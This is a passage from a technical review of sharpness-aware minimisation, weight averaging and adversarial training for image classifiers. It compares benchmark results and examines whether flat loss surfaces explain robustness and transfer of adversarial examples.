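The attack's objective is no longer the training loss, so the problem is bi-level rather than min-max. The outer gradient therefore includes a term for how x′ changes with θ, called the implicit gradient. Where the projection has no effect, this term is α times the mixed second derivatives of the loss, multiplied by the input gradient at x′. It is zero for any pixel value held at its limit. With a sign step, it would be zero almost everywhere, because a small change in θ doesn't usually flip a sign.

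The implicit gradient can be large. For the earlier two-input classifier, with θ = (2, −1), x = (1, 0.5) and α = 1, the attack moves x to x′ = (0.635, 0.682). With x′ held fixed, the parameter gradient there is (−0.227, −0.244). The implicit term adds (−0.136, −0.198), which is nearly three quarters as long.

A finite difference can estimate this term from two more parameter gradients. That brings the total to four passes, the same as adversarial training with three-step PGD, so the method is worth using only if it outperforms that baseline.

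### Changing the norm of the attack

Mehouachi and Jabari's own remedy keeps the single step but limits its p-norm, with p between 2 and infinity. For the gradient (4, 1) used earlier to compare norms, with ε = 0.1, p = 4 gives a step of (0.096, 0.061). The second entry lies between the 0.1 of the sign step and the 0.024 of the Euclidean step. A lower p moves entries with small gradients less.

No single value of p worked well everywhere. On CIFAR-10, training with p of 32 or more eventually collapsed, while p of 2 or 4 gave weak protection. The weak protection is expected, since for a CIFAR image the step at p = 4 is at most 13% as long as a sign step. The adaptive version chooses p for each image, lowering it when the gradient is concentrated in a few entries so that the step stays closer to the gradient's direction. This adds only some arithmetic on a gradient the attack has already computed.

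To compare methods, Mehouachi and Jabari ran theirs under the protocol of the FastAT Benchmark, which trains a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs at ε = 8/255. These are accuracies in per cent against AutoAttack, with training time relative to plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.3 | 16.6 | 1.00 |
| RS-FGSM | 43.1 | 21.4 | 0.95 |
| N-FGSM | 47.8 | 24.9 | 0.97 |
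| Adaptive norm | 46.8 | 24.3 | 1.02 |
| GradAlign | 48.0 | 25.4 | 2.81 |
| FGSM-PCO | 48.5 | 20.0 | 1.50 |
| Adaptive norm, noise and consistency term | 49.6 | 26.4 | 1.42 |
| LIET | 50.0 | 26.6 | 1.31 |
| NuAT | 50.1 | 14.4 | 1.47 |
| PGD | 44.3 | 21.4 | 3.48 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.5 | 26.9 | 3.52 |

Plain FGSM scores above zero here because the benchmark keeps the checkpoint that did best against PGD on validation images. FGSM-PCO, like FAST-BAT, comes from a bi-level view of the problem, but the benchmark doesn't include FAST-BAT.

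On its own, the adaptive norm does slightly worse than N-FGSM, which just adds noise. It comes close to the best single-step methods when combined with noise and a consistency term, which penalises differences between the outputs at the noisy starting point and at x′. Mehouachi and Jabari also tried replacing the adaptive norm in this combination with an ordinary sign step. One of three runs collapsed, with validation accuracy against PGD falling from 47% to 16%. The other two reached 49.3% against AutoAttack, almost the same as with the adaptive norm. So in this combination, the adaptive norm seems to help mainly by making training more reliable.

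The adaptive norm doesn't fully prevent the collapse either. On CIFAR-100, training with the adaptive norm alone collapsed late in the run with the setting chosen for CIFAR-10, and the figure in the table comes from an earlier checkpoint.

Of the improvements in the table, averaging the weights over the course of multi-step training takes the least extra time. It raised PGD's robust accuracy by 6.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.5 on CIFAR-100, and added about 1% to the training time on CIFAR-10. The benchmark's settings also let Mehouachi and Jabari use averaged weights for their own single-step runs, so it is fairer to compare those runs with the last row. LIET comes within half a point of that row's robust accuracy on both datasets in well under half the time.

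### Three input steps or forty

Johnson and Rim tested both a short and a very long input search on MNIST. They also tested a method that computes no input gradients. A ReLU network is linear except where its activation functions set values to zero. At each hidden layer, the method subtracts the values before the activation function from the values after it. It then passes this difference through the remaining layers without their activation functions, which gives a vector the size of the network's output.

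Training then adds a random multiple of each such vector to the output and penalises the resulting loss, using the network's own prediction as the label. This discourages the network from responding strongly through its nonlinear parts. The updates still need parameter gradients, but there is no inner search.

Johnson and Rim trained the defended networks for input changes of up to 7.5% of the image's length. These are accuracies in per cent against AutoAttack:

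| Size of change | Undefended | No input gradients | 3-step PGD | 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98.6 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| 7.5% | 88.4 | 94.9 | 96.2 | 96.6 |
| 15% | 17.5 | 60.3 | 72.5 | 76.0 |
| Seconds per epoch | 5.4 | 12.7 | 13.4 | 110.5 |

Johnson and Rim emphasise that their method matches three-step PGD training for changes of up to 2%, but the undefended network is less than half a point behind at that size, so neither defence adds much. For larger changes, three-step PGD does better in almost the same time. Johnson and Rim also chose the network with the best validation accuracy from 25 random initialisations.

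At 7.5%, the first three steps gave about 94% of the improvement that forty steps gave over the undefended network. The other 37 took more than eight times as long and added only half a point. MNIST is an easy dataset and these are Euclidean attacks, so this result might not hold for sign steps on photographs.

### Perturbing only a few layers

In ordinary training, SAM's extra pass is half of the total computation, so shortening it saves more. *Layer-wise Adaptive Gradient Norm Penalizing Method for Efficient and Accurate Deep Learning* perturbs only the few layers that had the largest gradient norms in the previous step, which are mostly near the output. The first backward pass can stop at the earliest chosen layer, which saves most of that pass when all the chosen layers are near the output.

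The experiments compare this with Zhao and colleagues' mixture of two gradients and with LookSAM, which computes the uphill gradient only every few steps and reuses it in between. The table gives accuracy in per cent, followed by time per image relative to ordinary training, calculated from the reported throughput:

| Network and data | Ordinary | Mixture, all layers | LookSAM | A few layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
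| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 92.0 | 92.6 (1.43) | 92.1 (1.11) | 92.8 (1.09) |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 79.4 | 80.8 (1.64) | 80.1 (1.52) | 81.3 (1.20) |
| WideResNet-16, flower photographs | 69.8 | 74.8 (1.50) | 73.5 (1.28) | 75.6 (1.30) |
| Vision transformer, fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 | 90.7 | 91.5 (1.55) | 91.2 (1.54) | 91.4 (1.43) |

Perturbing one to four layers kept the whole accuracy gain in the first three rows and most of it in the fourth. The full version took only about one and a half times as long as ordinary training, because the time spent on data loading and other fixed work doesn't double. For LookSAM on CIFAR-100, the paper reports accuracy with a reuse interval of two steps and speed with an interval of four, so the two figures may come from different settings.

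The saving was smallest for the vision transformer, where training changed only two new layers at the end. Most of the computation there is the forward run through the frozen layers. Changing the last layers doesn't affect the frozen layers' output, so a program could store and reuse it, and the second pass would then take almost no computation.

The choice of layers to perturb affects the results. On CIFAR-100, perturbing the four layers with the largest gradient norms gave 81.3%, compared with 80.7% for four random layers and 80.0% for the four with the smallest norms. Perturbing eight layers gave 81.9%, and perturbing all of them gave 80.8%. The pattern was the same on the flower photographs. Perturbing every layer may therefore be slightly harmful as well as slow, though the standard deviations are around half a percentage point.

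### Reusing past steps

Ratchatorn and Tanaka (2026), in *EMASAM*, remove the extra gradient. Their method keeps a running average of the weights, which moves 1% of the way towards the current weights after every update. Each step computes a single gradient at a fixed distance from the average, in the direction of the current weights, and uses it to update the current weights. They test the averaged network.

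They compared EMASAM with averaging alone and with two other ways of saving passes. MSAM takes its direction from the optimiser's momentum, a running total of past gradients, and SS-SAM applies SAM to a random half of the steps. These are accuracies in per cent:

| Training | Passes | WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 81.5 | 76.5 | 69.2 |
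| Averaged weights | 1 | 82.0 | 76.5 | 71.0 |
| MSAM | 1 | 82.3 | 75.8 | 71.6 |
| EMASAM | 1 | 83.0 | 76.9 | 72.0 |
| SS-SAM | 1.5 | 83.0 | 76.6 | 69.6 |
| SAM | 2 | 84.1 | 76.7 | 71.2 |

EMASAM beat SAM on ImageNet with half the gradient passes and lost to it by a point on CIFAR-100 with this network. The comparison somewhat favours EMASAM, because Ratchatorn and Tanaka tested nine distances for it on a ResNet-50 and used the best one throughout, but gave SAM its standard radius. They also didn't test SAM with averaged weights, so some of EMASAM's lead may come from the averaging.

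Ratchatorn and Tanaka describe the direction as a softer version of SAM's worst case, but it isn't generally uphill. Write d for the current weights minus the average, G for the gradient used in the latest update and s for the learning rate. Each update gives

d_new = 0.99 · (d − sG)

so d is a weighted sum of past training steps, and those steps went downhill on their own batches. The direction leads uphill mainly where the weights have been bouncing from side to side across a narrow valley. EMASAM may penalise sharpness in those directions, but it doesn't penalise the gradient norm in the way that SAM does. Direction still matters, because moving the same distance from the average in a random direction gave only 60.6% with the ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

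None of these shortcuts can save much computation in adversarial training. With ten input steps, AWP's parameter step is one pass in twelve, so removing that pass would save about 8%.

### Where to spend the next pass

The gains below come from different experiments, so they give a rough idea of what each method offers but not a ranking. The pass counts are for one training update, except for AWT, where they cover a whole attack on one image.

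| Method | Passes | Extra memory | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged weights, ordinary training | 1 | one copy of the weights | 0.1 to 1.9 points on ImageNet |
| EMASAM | 1 | one copy of the weights | 0.4 to 2.8 points on ImageNet |
| SAM on a few layers | between 1 and 2 | changes to those layers | 1.8 points on CIFAR-100 |
| SAM | 2 | one change to the weights | 0.3 to 2.0 points on ImageNet |
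| Single-step adversarial training with noise | 2 | one altered batch | 47.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
| Multi-step adversarial training, averaged weights | K + 1 | one altered batch, one copy of the weights | 50.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
| AWP | K + 2 | one altered batch, one change to the weights | 2.6 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
| AWT | 440, against 400 for PGN | one retuned surrogate per image | 9.4 points of transfer to transformers |

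In ordinary training, weight averaging is the first choice because it needs no extra pass. If there is time for more computation, perturbing a few layers near the output gives most of SAM's benefit.

In adversarial training, the first passes should go to input steps. With a single input step, adding a parameter step would increase compute by 50%, and a second input step is probably the better choice because it also makes a collapse less likely. By about ten input steps, a parameter step adds only 9% and is much more useful than an eleventh input step. The parameter step becomes the better choice somewhere between these two cases, perhaps around three input steps, but the published experiments don't show where. A second parameter step isn't worth the extra compute at any number of input steps.

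An attacker should likewise sample the input first and retune afterwards. Retuning makes most sense for a few valuable images, since it must be repeated for each one. For a very large number of images, an attacker with training data would do better to prepare one surrogate in advance and reuse it.

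## Do these methods work because the loss becomes flat?

Flatness probably explains some of the benefit, but no experiment has isolated its effect. The usual explanation combines three claims that need separate evidence: the method makes the loss less sensitive to the parameters, this lower sensitivity causes the improvement, and the method helps in practice. The claim about cause has the weakest support, and the claim about practical benefit has the strongest. AWP raised the robust accuracy of five training methods, and two research groups found that AWT's examples transfer better than PGN's.

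The argument for a causal link is that the training and test loss surfaces have similar shapes but are slightly shifted from each other. Parameters in a wide basin of the training surface still have a low loss after the shift, while those in a narrow basin may not. For an attacker, the surrogate and target models take the place of the training and test data.

### How much flatter the loss becomes

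*Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) measures flatness by changing a network's weights and recording how much its loss on adversarial examples rises. It limits the change in each layer to a fraction ξ of the size of that layer's weights, as AWP does. The average-case measure is the mean rise over ten random changes with ξ = 0.5. The worst-case measure is the largest rise found in ten attempts to search for the most harmful change, with ξ = 0.00075. Both measures use new adversarial examples for the changed network, because the old ones would understate its loss.

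They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in many ways. These are some of the results, where robust error is the percentage of images misclassified under AutoAttack:

| Training | Average rise in loss | Worst-case rise | Robust error, last epoch | Robust error, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 1.21 | 6.48 | 62.8 | 54.6 |
| AWP | 0.35 | 2.68 | 54.3 | 53.6 |
| AutoAugment (stronger image distortions) | 0.49 | 0.69 | 54.0 | 53.5 |
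| Entropy-SGD (an optimiser that seeks wide basins) | 0.28 | 1.80 | 58.6 | 56.9 |
| Label smoothing (targets below full certainty) | 0.65 | 2.72 | 61.2 | 54.0 |
| Weight averaging | 1.28 | 5.98 | 60.0 | 53.0 |
| Extra unlabelled images | 0.32 | 1.20 | 48.9 | 48.9 |

AWP makes the loss flatter by both measures, but it doesn't produce the flattest loss even in the worst case, which it is designed to improve. AutoAugment has a much smaller worst-case rise in loss without perturbing any parameters.

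These measures don't isolate the gradient norm, because curvature also contributes to the rise in loss. There is less direct evidence about the norm itself. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, setting α above 1 made the gradient norm fall very fast, but test error rose. For attacks, AWT's examples were about 17% less sensitive to small parameter noise than PGN's. So the methods can lower sensitivity, but this doesn't always come with better results.

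### Sharpness depends on how the network is written

A network's sharpness can change while its predictions stay the same. The example of rescaled layers showed this for the gradient norm, and *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) raises the same objection to the common Hessian measures. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) objects more broadly that rewriting the parameters in other coordinates can turn a sharp minimum into a flat one, or the reverse, while the network computes the same function.

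In one of Stutz and colleagues' networks, scaling the weights up reduced the largest Hessian eigenvalue from 1,990 to 505, and scaling them down instead raised it to 7,936. Neither change affected robustness. They also found no correlation between this eigenvalue and robustness across their networks.

The usual reply is to measure changes to the weights relative to their size, as ASAM, AWP, and Stutz and colleagues do. The 2019 measure likewise multiplies curvature by the squared weight norm. Accounting for weight size answers the objection about rescaled layers, but not the broader objection.

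Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, gives an example that needs no unusual coordinates. A classifier's last layer has one weight vector per class. Adding the same vector to all of them changes every class score by the same amount, so the predicted probabilities stay the same, but the weight norm changes and a common version of the 2019 measure can become arbitrarily large. Even setting one class's weights to zero, the standard convention, doubles that measure on average compared with subtracting the mean weight vector from every class. Opazo recommends subtracting the mean, which gives the smallest value for the same predictions.

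The relative limits in AWP and in Stutz and colleagues' measures have the same problem, because they allow larger perturbations when the last layer's weights are larger. This probably has little effect on their comparisons, because the gradients of the class weights always sum to zero. Plain gradient steps on the loss therefore never change the component that all classes share, and weight decay shrinks it.

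### Flatness and robust accuracy

Across all the networks that Stutz and colleagues trained, the average-case flatness measure had a correlation of 0.85 with the loss on adversarial test images, compared with 0.54 for the worst-case measure. Within a single training run, both measures worsened as robust overfitting set in, so early stopping selected a flatter network.

However, the loss on adversarial images can change without much change in accuracy. Random guessing among ten classes gives a loss of about 2.3, and overfitted networks reached about 4 because they were confidently wrong. Making such a network less confident lowers its loss but may not correct any answers. For example, label smoothing nearly halved the average-case measure but lowered final robust error by only 1.6 points. Across the 19 training methods in the full version of the table above, the correlation between average-case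 flatness and final robust error is about 0.66.

Entropy-SGD is an exception to the pattern, since it had the smallest average rise in loss of the 19 methods but only the tenth-lowest robust error. With early stopping, its error was 56.9%, worse than the 54.6% of plain adversarial training. AWP showed a similar mismatch when its limit was too large.

Much of the correlation may come from robust overfitting. Across the same 19 methods, the flatness of the final network barely correlates with the robust error under early stopping. Weight averaging, for instance, ended with one of the sharper networks but had the second-lowest error when stopped early. This comparison isn't conclusive, because the flatness figures describe the final networks and not the early-stopped ones.

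Stutz and colleagues found that pretrained models from RobustBench, which were all early-stopped, were both flatter and more robust than their own models. But many of the RobustBench models used larger architectures, which could also have made them more robust.

Flatness doesn't seem to be necessary for accuracy on normal data either. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports that both sharp and flat models could generalise perfectly on synthetic tasks. It suggests that sharpness partly reflects the complexity of the function the model has learned.

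### Flat because the network is confident

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, show how confidence alone can make the loss flat. Let W be the weights of the last layer, φ the features that enter it and pⱼ the probability of class j. Their measure of sharpness for one image is

‖W‖² · ‖φ‖² · Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

The last factor approaches zero as the network becomes certain of any class, including a wrong one.

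They multiplied the last layer's weights by factors from 0.25 to 50. With large factors, the loss stayed almost constant along the path of an attack and then rose suddenly. Their theory predicts this kind of local stability. But multiplying all the class scores by the same positive number never changes which is highest, so every input that fooled the original network still fools the scaled one, however flat its loss is.

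The small classifier behaves the same way. Multiplying θ = (2, −1) by ten reduces the parameter gradient at the normal input from 0.204 to about 0.0000003, but the classifier still misclassifies the adversarial input x′ = (0.4, 1.1).

Attacks can also end in flat regions. During a ten-step PGD attack with ε = 8/255, the sharpness of the ResNet-18 peaked near the decision boundary and then fell almost to zero, while the loss kept rising. Walter and colleagues call these flat regions, where the model is confidently wrong, the "uncanny valley".

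The loss on the correct label still has a large gradient there, contrary to their claim that gradients nearly vanish. When the network gives all its probability to a wrong class, the gradient with respect to W has length √2·‖φ‖, the largest possible for those features. In the small classifier, multiplying θ by ten reduces the curvature along the gradient at x′ from 0.335 to 0.062 but raises the gradient norm from 0.672 to 1.115. An adversarial example can therefore lie where curvature is low and parameter sensitivity is high. A penalty on the gradient norm and a search for low curvature may favour quite different examples.

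### A faulty guarantee

Walter and colleagues also derive a limit on how much a small input change can raise the loss. The limit has a curvature term and a remainder but no gradient term, because the gradient is zero at a minimum. They don't present it as a tight guarantee. Opazo shows that the limit can fail, because at a minimum of the average training loss the gradients of individual images cancel without each being zero.

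The counterexample has three training inputs, all equal to 1. Two have label 1 and one has label 0. The best classifier gives label 1 a probability of 2/3. For an input with label 1, changing its value from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss by 0.00232. The formula's upper bound on this rise is 0.000011, which is more than 210 times too small.

Opazo's corrected bound restores the gradient. For a change d in the features, the loss rises by at most

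‖d‖ · ‖g‖ + (D²/8) · ‖d‖²

where g is now the gradient with respect to the features and D is the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. This bound doesn't change when the same vector is added to every class.

The missing gradient term also matters in trained networks. Opazo tested 2,048 images on each of five CIFAR-10 ResNets, moving the features in the direction that raises the loss fastest. For a move of 0.1% of the features' length, the gradient term was typically about ten times the curvature term. The corrected bound was close to the actual rise in loss for very small moves but about 38 times too large for a 1% move. The larger effect of the gradient term for small moves gives some support to penalising a gradient norm, although this gradient is with respect to the features and not the parameters.

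### Robust to inputs but sharp in the parameters

Adversarial training can make a network less sensitive to its input and at the same time more sharply curved in its parameters. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, explain this with a term that links the two. For a small Euclidean input change, the loss at the worst x′ is approximately L + ε‖∇_x L‖. Differentiating twice with respect to the parameters gives the ordinary Hessian plus, among other terms,

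(ε/‖∇_x L‖) · CᵀC

where C contains the mixed second derivatives, which describe how each slope in the input changes with each parameter. Along a unit direction v in parameter space, this cross term adds curvature of ε‖Cv‖²/‖∇_x L‖. The added curvature is never negative, and if C stays the same, it grows as the input gradient shrinks. Xu and Zhang conclude that a network can't fit adversarial examples well and be flat in every direction.

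Xu and Zhang measured the largest Hessian eigenvalues of a PreAct ResNet-18 throughout training on CIFAR-10. The eigenvalues were much larger with adversarial training than with ordinary training, and with adversarial training they rose about fourfold between epochs 100 and 150, while robust accuracy on test images declined. AWP held the eigenvalues down and reduced overfitting, but its training loss stayed high. They suggest that AWP may penalise curvature too strongly in directions needed for robustness.

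The comparison with ordinary training uses the Hessian of the adversarial loss for one network and the Hessian of the normal loss for the other, so part of the difference may come from the losses rather than the parameters.

The derivation is weaker than the measurements. Xu and Zhang treat the other terms in the second derivative as negligible, but they aren't negligible in the small classifier. At the normal input, before multiplying by ε, the curvatures in the cross term total 0.304, while those in the full second derivative of the input gradient norm total only 0.146.

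Another problem is that the experiments use attacks that limit the change to each pixel value. For these attacks, the paper's formula keeps only pixels whose input gradient is exactly zero, so the cross term vanishes for almost all parameter values. The derivation therefore shows how the two sensitivities can move in opposite directions, but does not show that they must.

There is still good reason to treat input sensitivity and parameter sensitivity as separate quantities. Chen and colleagues found a strong correlation between the two gradient norms in a fixed network, whereas C describes how the input gradient changes when training changes the network. AWP's results also suggest that the two sensitivities are distinct, because a worst-case parameter step would add little to adversarial training if reducing input sensitivity also removed parameter sensitivity.

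### Changing flatness on purpose

A correlation can't show that flatness causes the benefit, so some researchers have added a flatness measure to the training loss to test its effect. Opazo examined one such experiment, on networks that memorise their training data long before they generalise. The experiment penalised the last-layer measure that changes when you add the same vector to every class.

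In 45 paired tests, Opazo started with two versions of a model that made identical predictions and applied one training step to each. With the original measure, large shared vectors made the two models' predictions diverge, but the predictions stayed aligned when the corrected measure was used. The original penalty therefore depends partly on how the model is parameterised, and its effect on generalisation can't be attributed to flatness alone.

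Evidence from other interventions is also mixed. Dauphin and colleagues' tests with activation functions suggest that the curvature information in a training step matters, but their penalty on total curvature barely helped, which is hard to explain if any reduction in curvature is useful. In adversarial training, random weight noise could make the loss as flat as AWP did, but doing so lowered robust accuracy.

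### What flatness leaves out of transfer

For attacks, Fan, Li and colleagues, in *Transferability Bound Theory*, published at NeurIPS in 2024, ask whether a flat adversarial example must transfer well. They write the target's loss as the surrogate's loss plus a difference D, and derive an upper bound on the average of D² at the adversarial example x′ = x + δ. With c for a constant no larger than 1, the bound is the average over images of the sum of

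- D(x)² + c‖δ‖² · ‖∇_x D(x)‖², the difference between the models at the normal image
- (1 + c)‖δ‖² · ‖∇_x L(x′)‖², the surrogate's input gradient
- 2‖δ‖² · Σᵢ |∂²L(x′)/∂xᵢ²|, the surrogate's curvature along each input axis

All the flatness here is in the input, so the bound doesn't test AWT's argument about parameters directly.

Fan and colleagues conclude that flatness alone doesn't guarantee transfer, because an example with a small gradient can still have high curvature. They use "flatness" to mean only a small gradient, whereas many people would also require low curvature. Even if both are small, the difference between the models remains in this bound, so flatness isn't sufficient under either definition.

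They also infer that a surrogate only needs to make predictions close to the target's. But the bound also includes the difference in input gradients, and networks with similar predictions can have quite different gradients. Adversarial examples made on one ResNet-50 often fail even on another ResNet-50 that was trained separately.

The bound is less useful for realistic attacks because it assumes ‖δ‖² is small. With ε = 16/255 and a 224-by-224 colour image, ‖δ‖² can reach about 590. Because it is only an upper bound, a large value doesn't mean an example will transfer badly. The filtered fingerprints, which survived pruning but often failed on other networks, are more direct evidence that insensitivity isn't enough for transfer.

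Fan and colleagues' attack, TPA, penalises the average input gradient norm at random points around x′, using a finite difference. TPA is very close to PGN. They report an average success rate of 90% on transformers, but their tests seem easier than most. MI examples built on a ResNet-50 fooled their vision transformer 43% of the time, compared with 12% to 15% in the tests of AWT.

### Surrogates from early in training

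Adversarial examples transfer better from a surrogate if its training stops early, and *Going Further* (Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon, 2023) links this to sharpness. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs, dividing the learning rate by ten at epochs 50 and 100. For each of ten targets, transfer was highest between epochs 51 and 55. The Hessian's largest eigenvalue and its trace, both measures of sharpness, fell abruptly when the learning rate did. Afterwards, sharpness slowly rose and transfer declined.

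An older explanation is that networks first learn robust features, which small input changes can't easily disturb, and only later learn fragile ones. To test this, Gubri and colleagues trained surrogates on two altered versions of CIFAR-10, one with mostly robust features and one with mostly fragile ones. Transfer rose and fell in much the same way for both, but under the older explanation it should have kept improving for the surrogate trained on fragile features.

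They also moved the drop in learning rate to different epochs, and the peak in transfer moved with it; with a constant learning rate, there was no peak. This shows that the learning rate affects transfer, but it doesn't isolate the effect of sharpness. A lower learning rate also reduces the random movement of the parameters and lets the training loss fall, which makes the network more confident. Higher confidence can reduce the Hessian by itself, although it can't easily explain why sharpness later rose again while the loss continued to fall.

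Training the surrogate with SAM is a more direct test. SAM improved transfer by up to 28.8 percentage points over early stopping, and six other optimisers that reduce sharpness also improved transfer over ordinary training. The best results came from an unusually large radius, which left accuracy on normal images similar to ordinary training, so better classification alone doesn't explain the improved transfer.

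This is good evidence that SAM's large worst-case step improves surrogates. It is weaker evidence that a small gradient norm improves them, because a step that large no longer approximates the gradient-norm penalty well. If the gradient norm were the main cause, the direct penalty in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* should have performed much closer to SAM.
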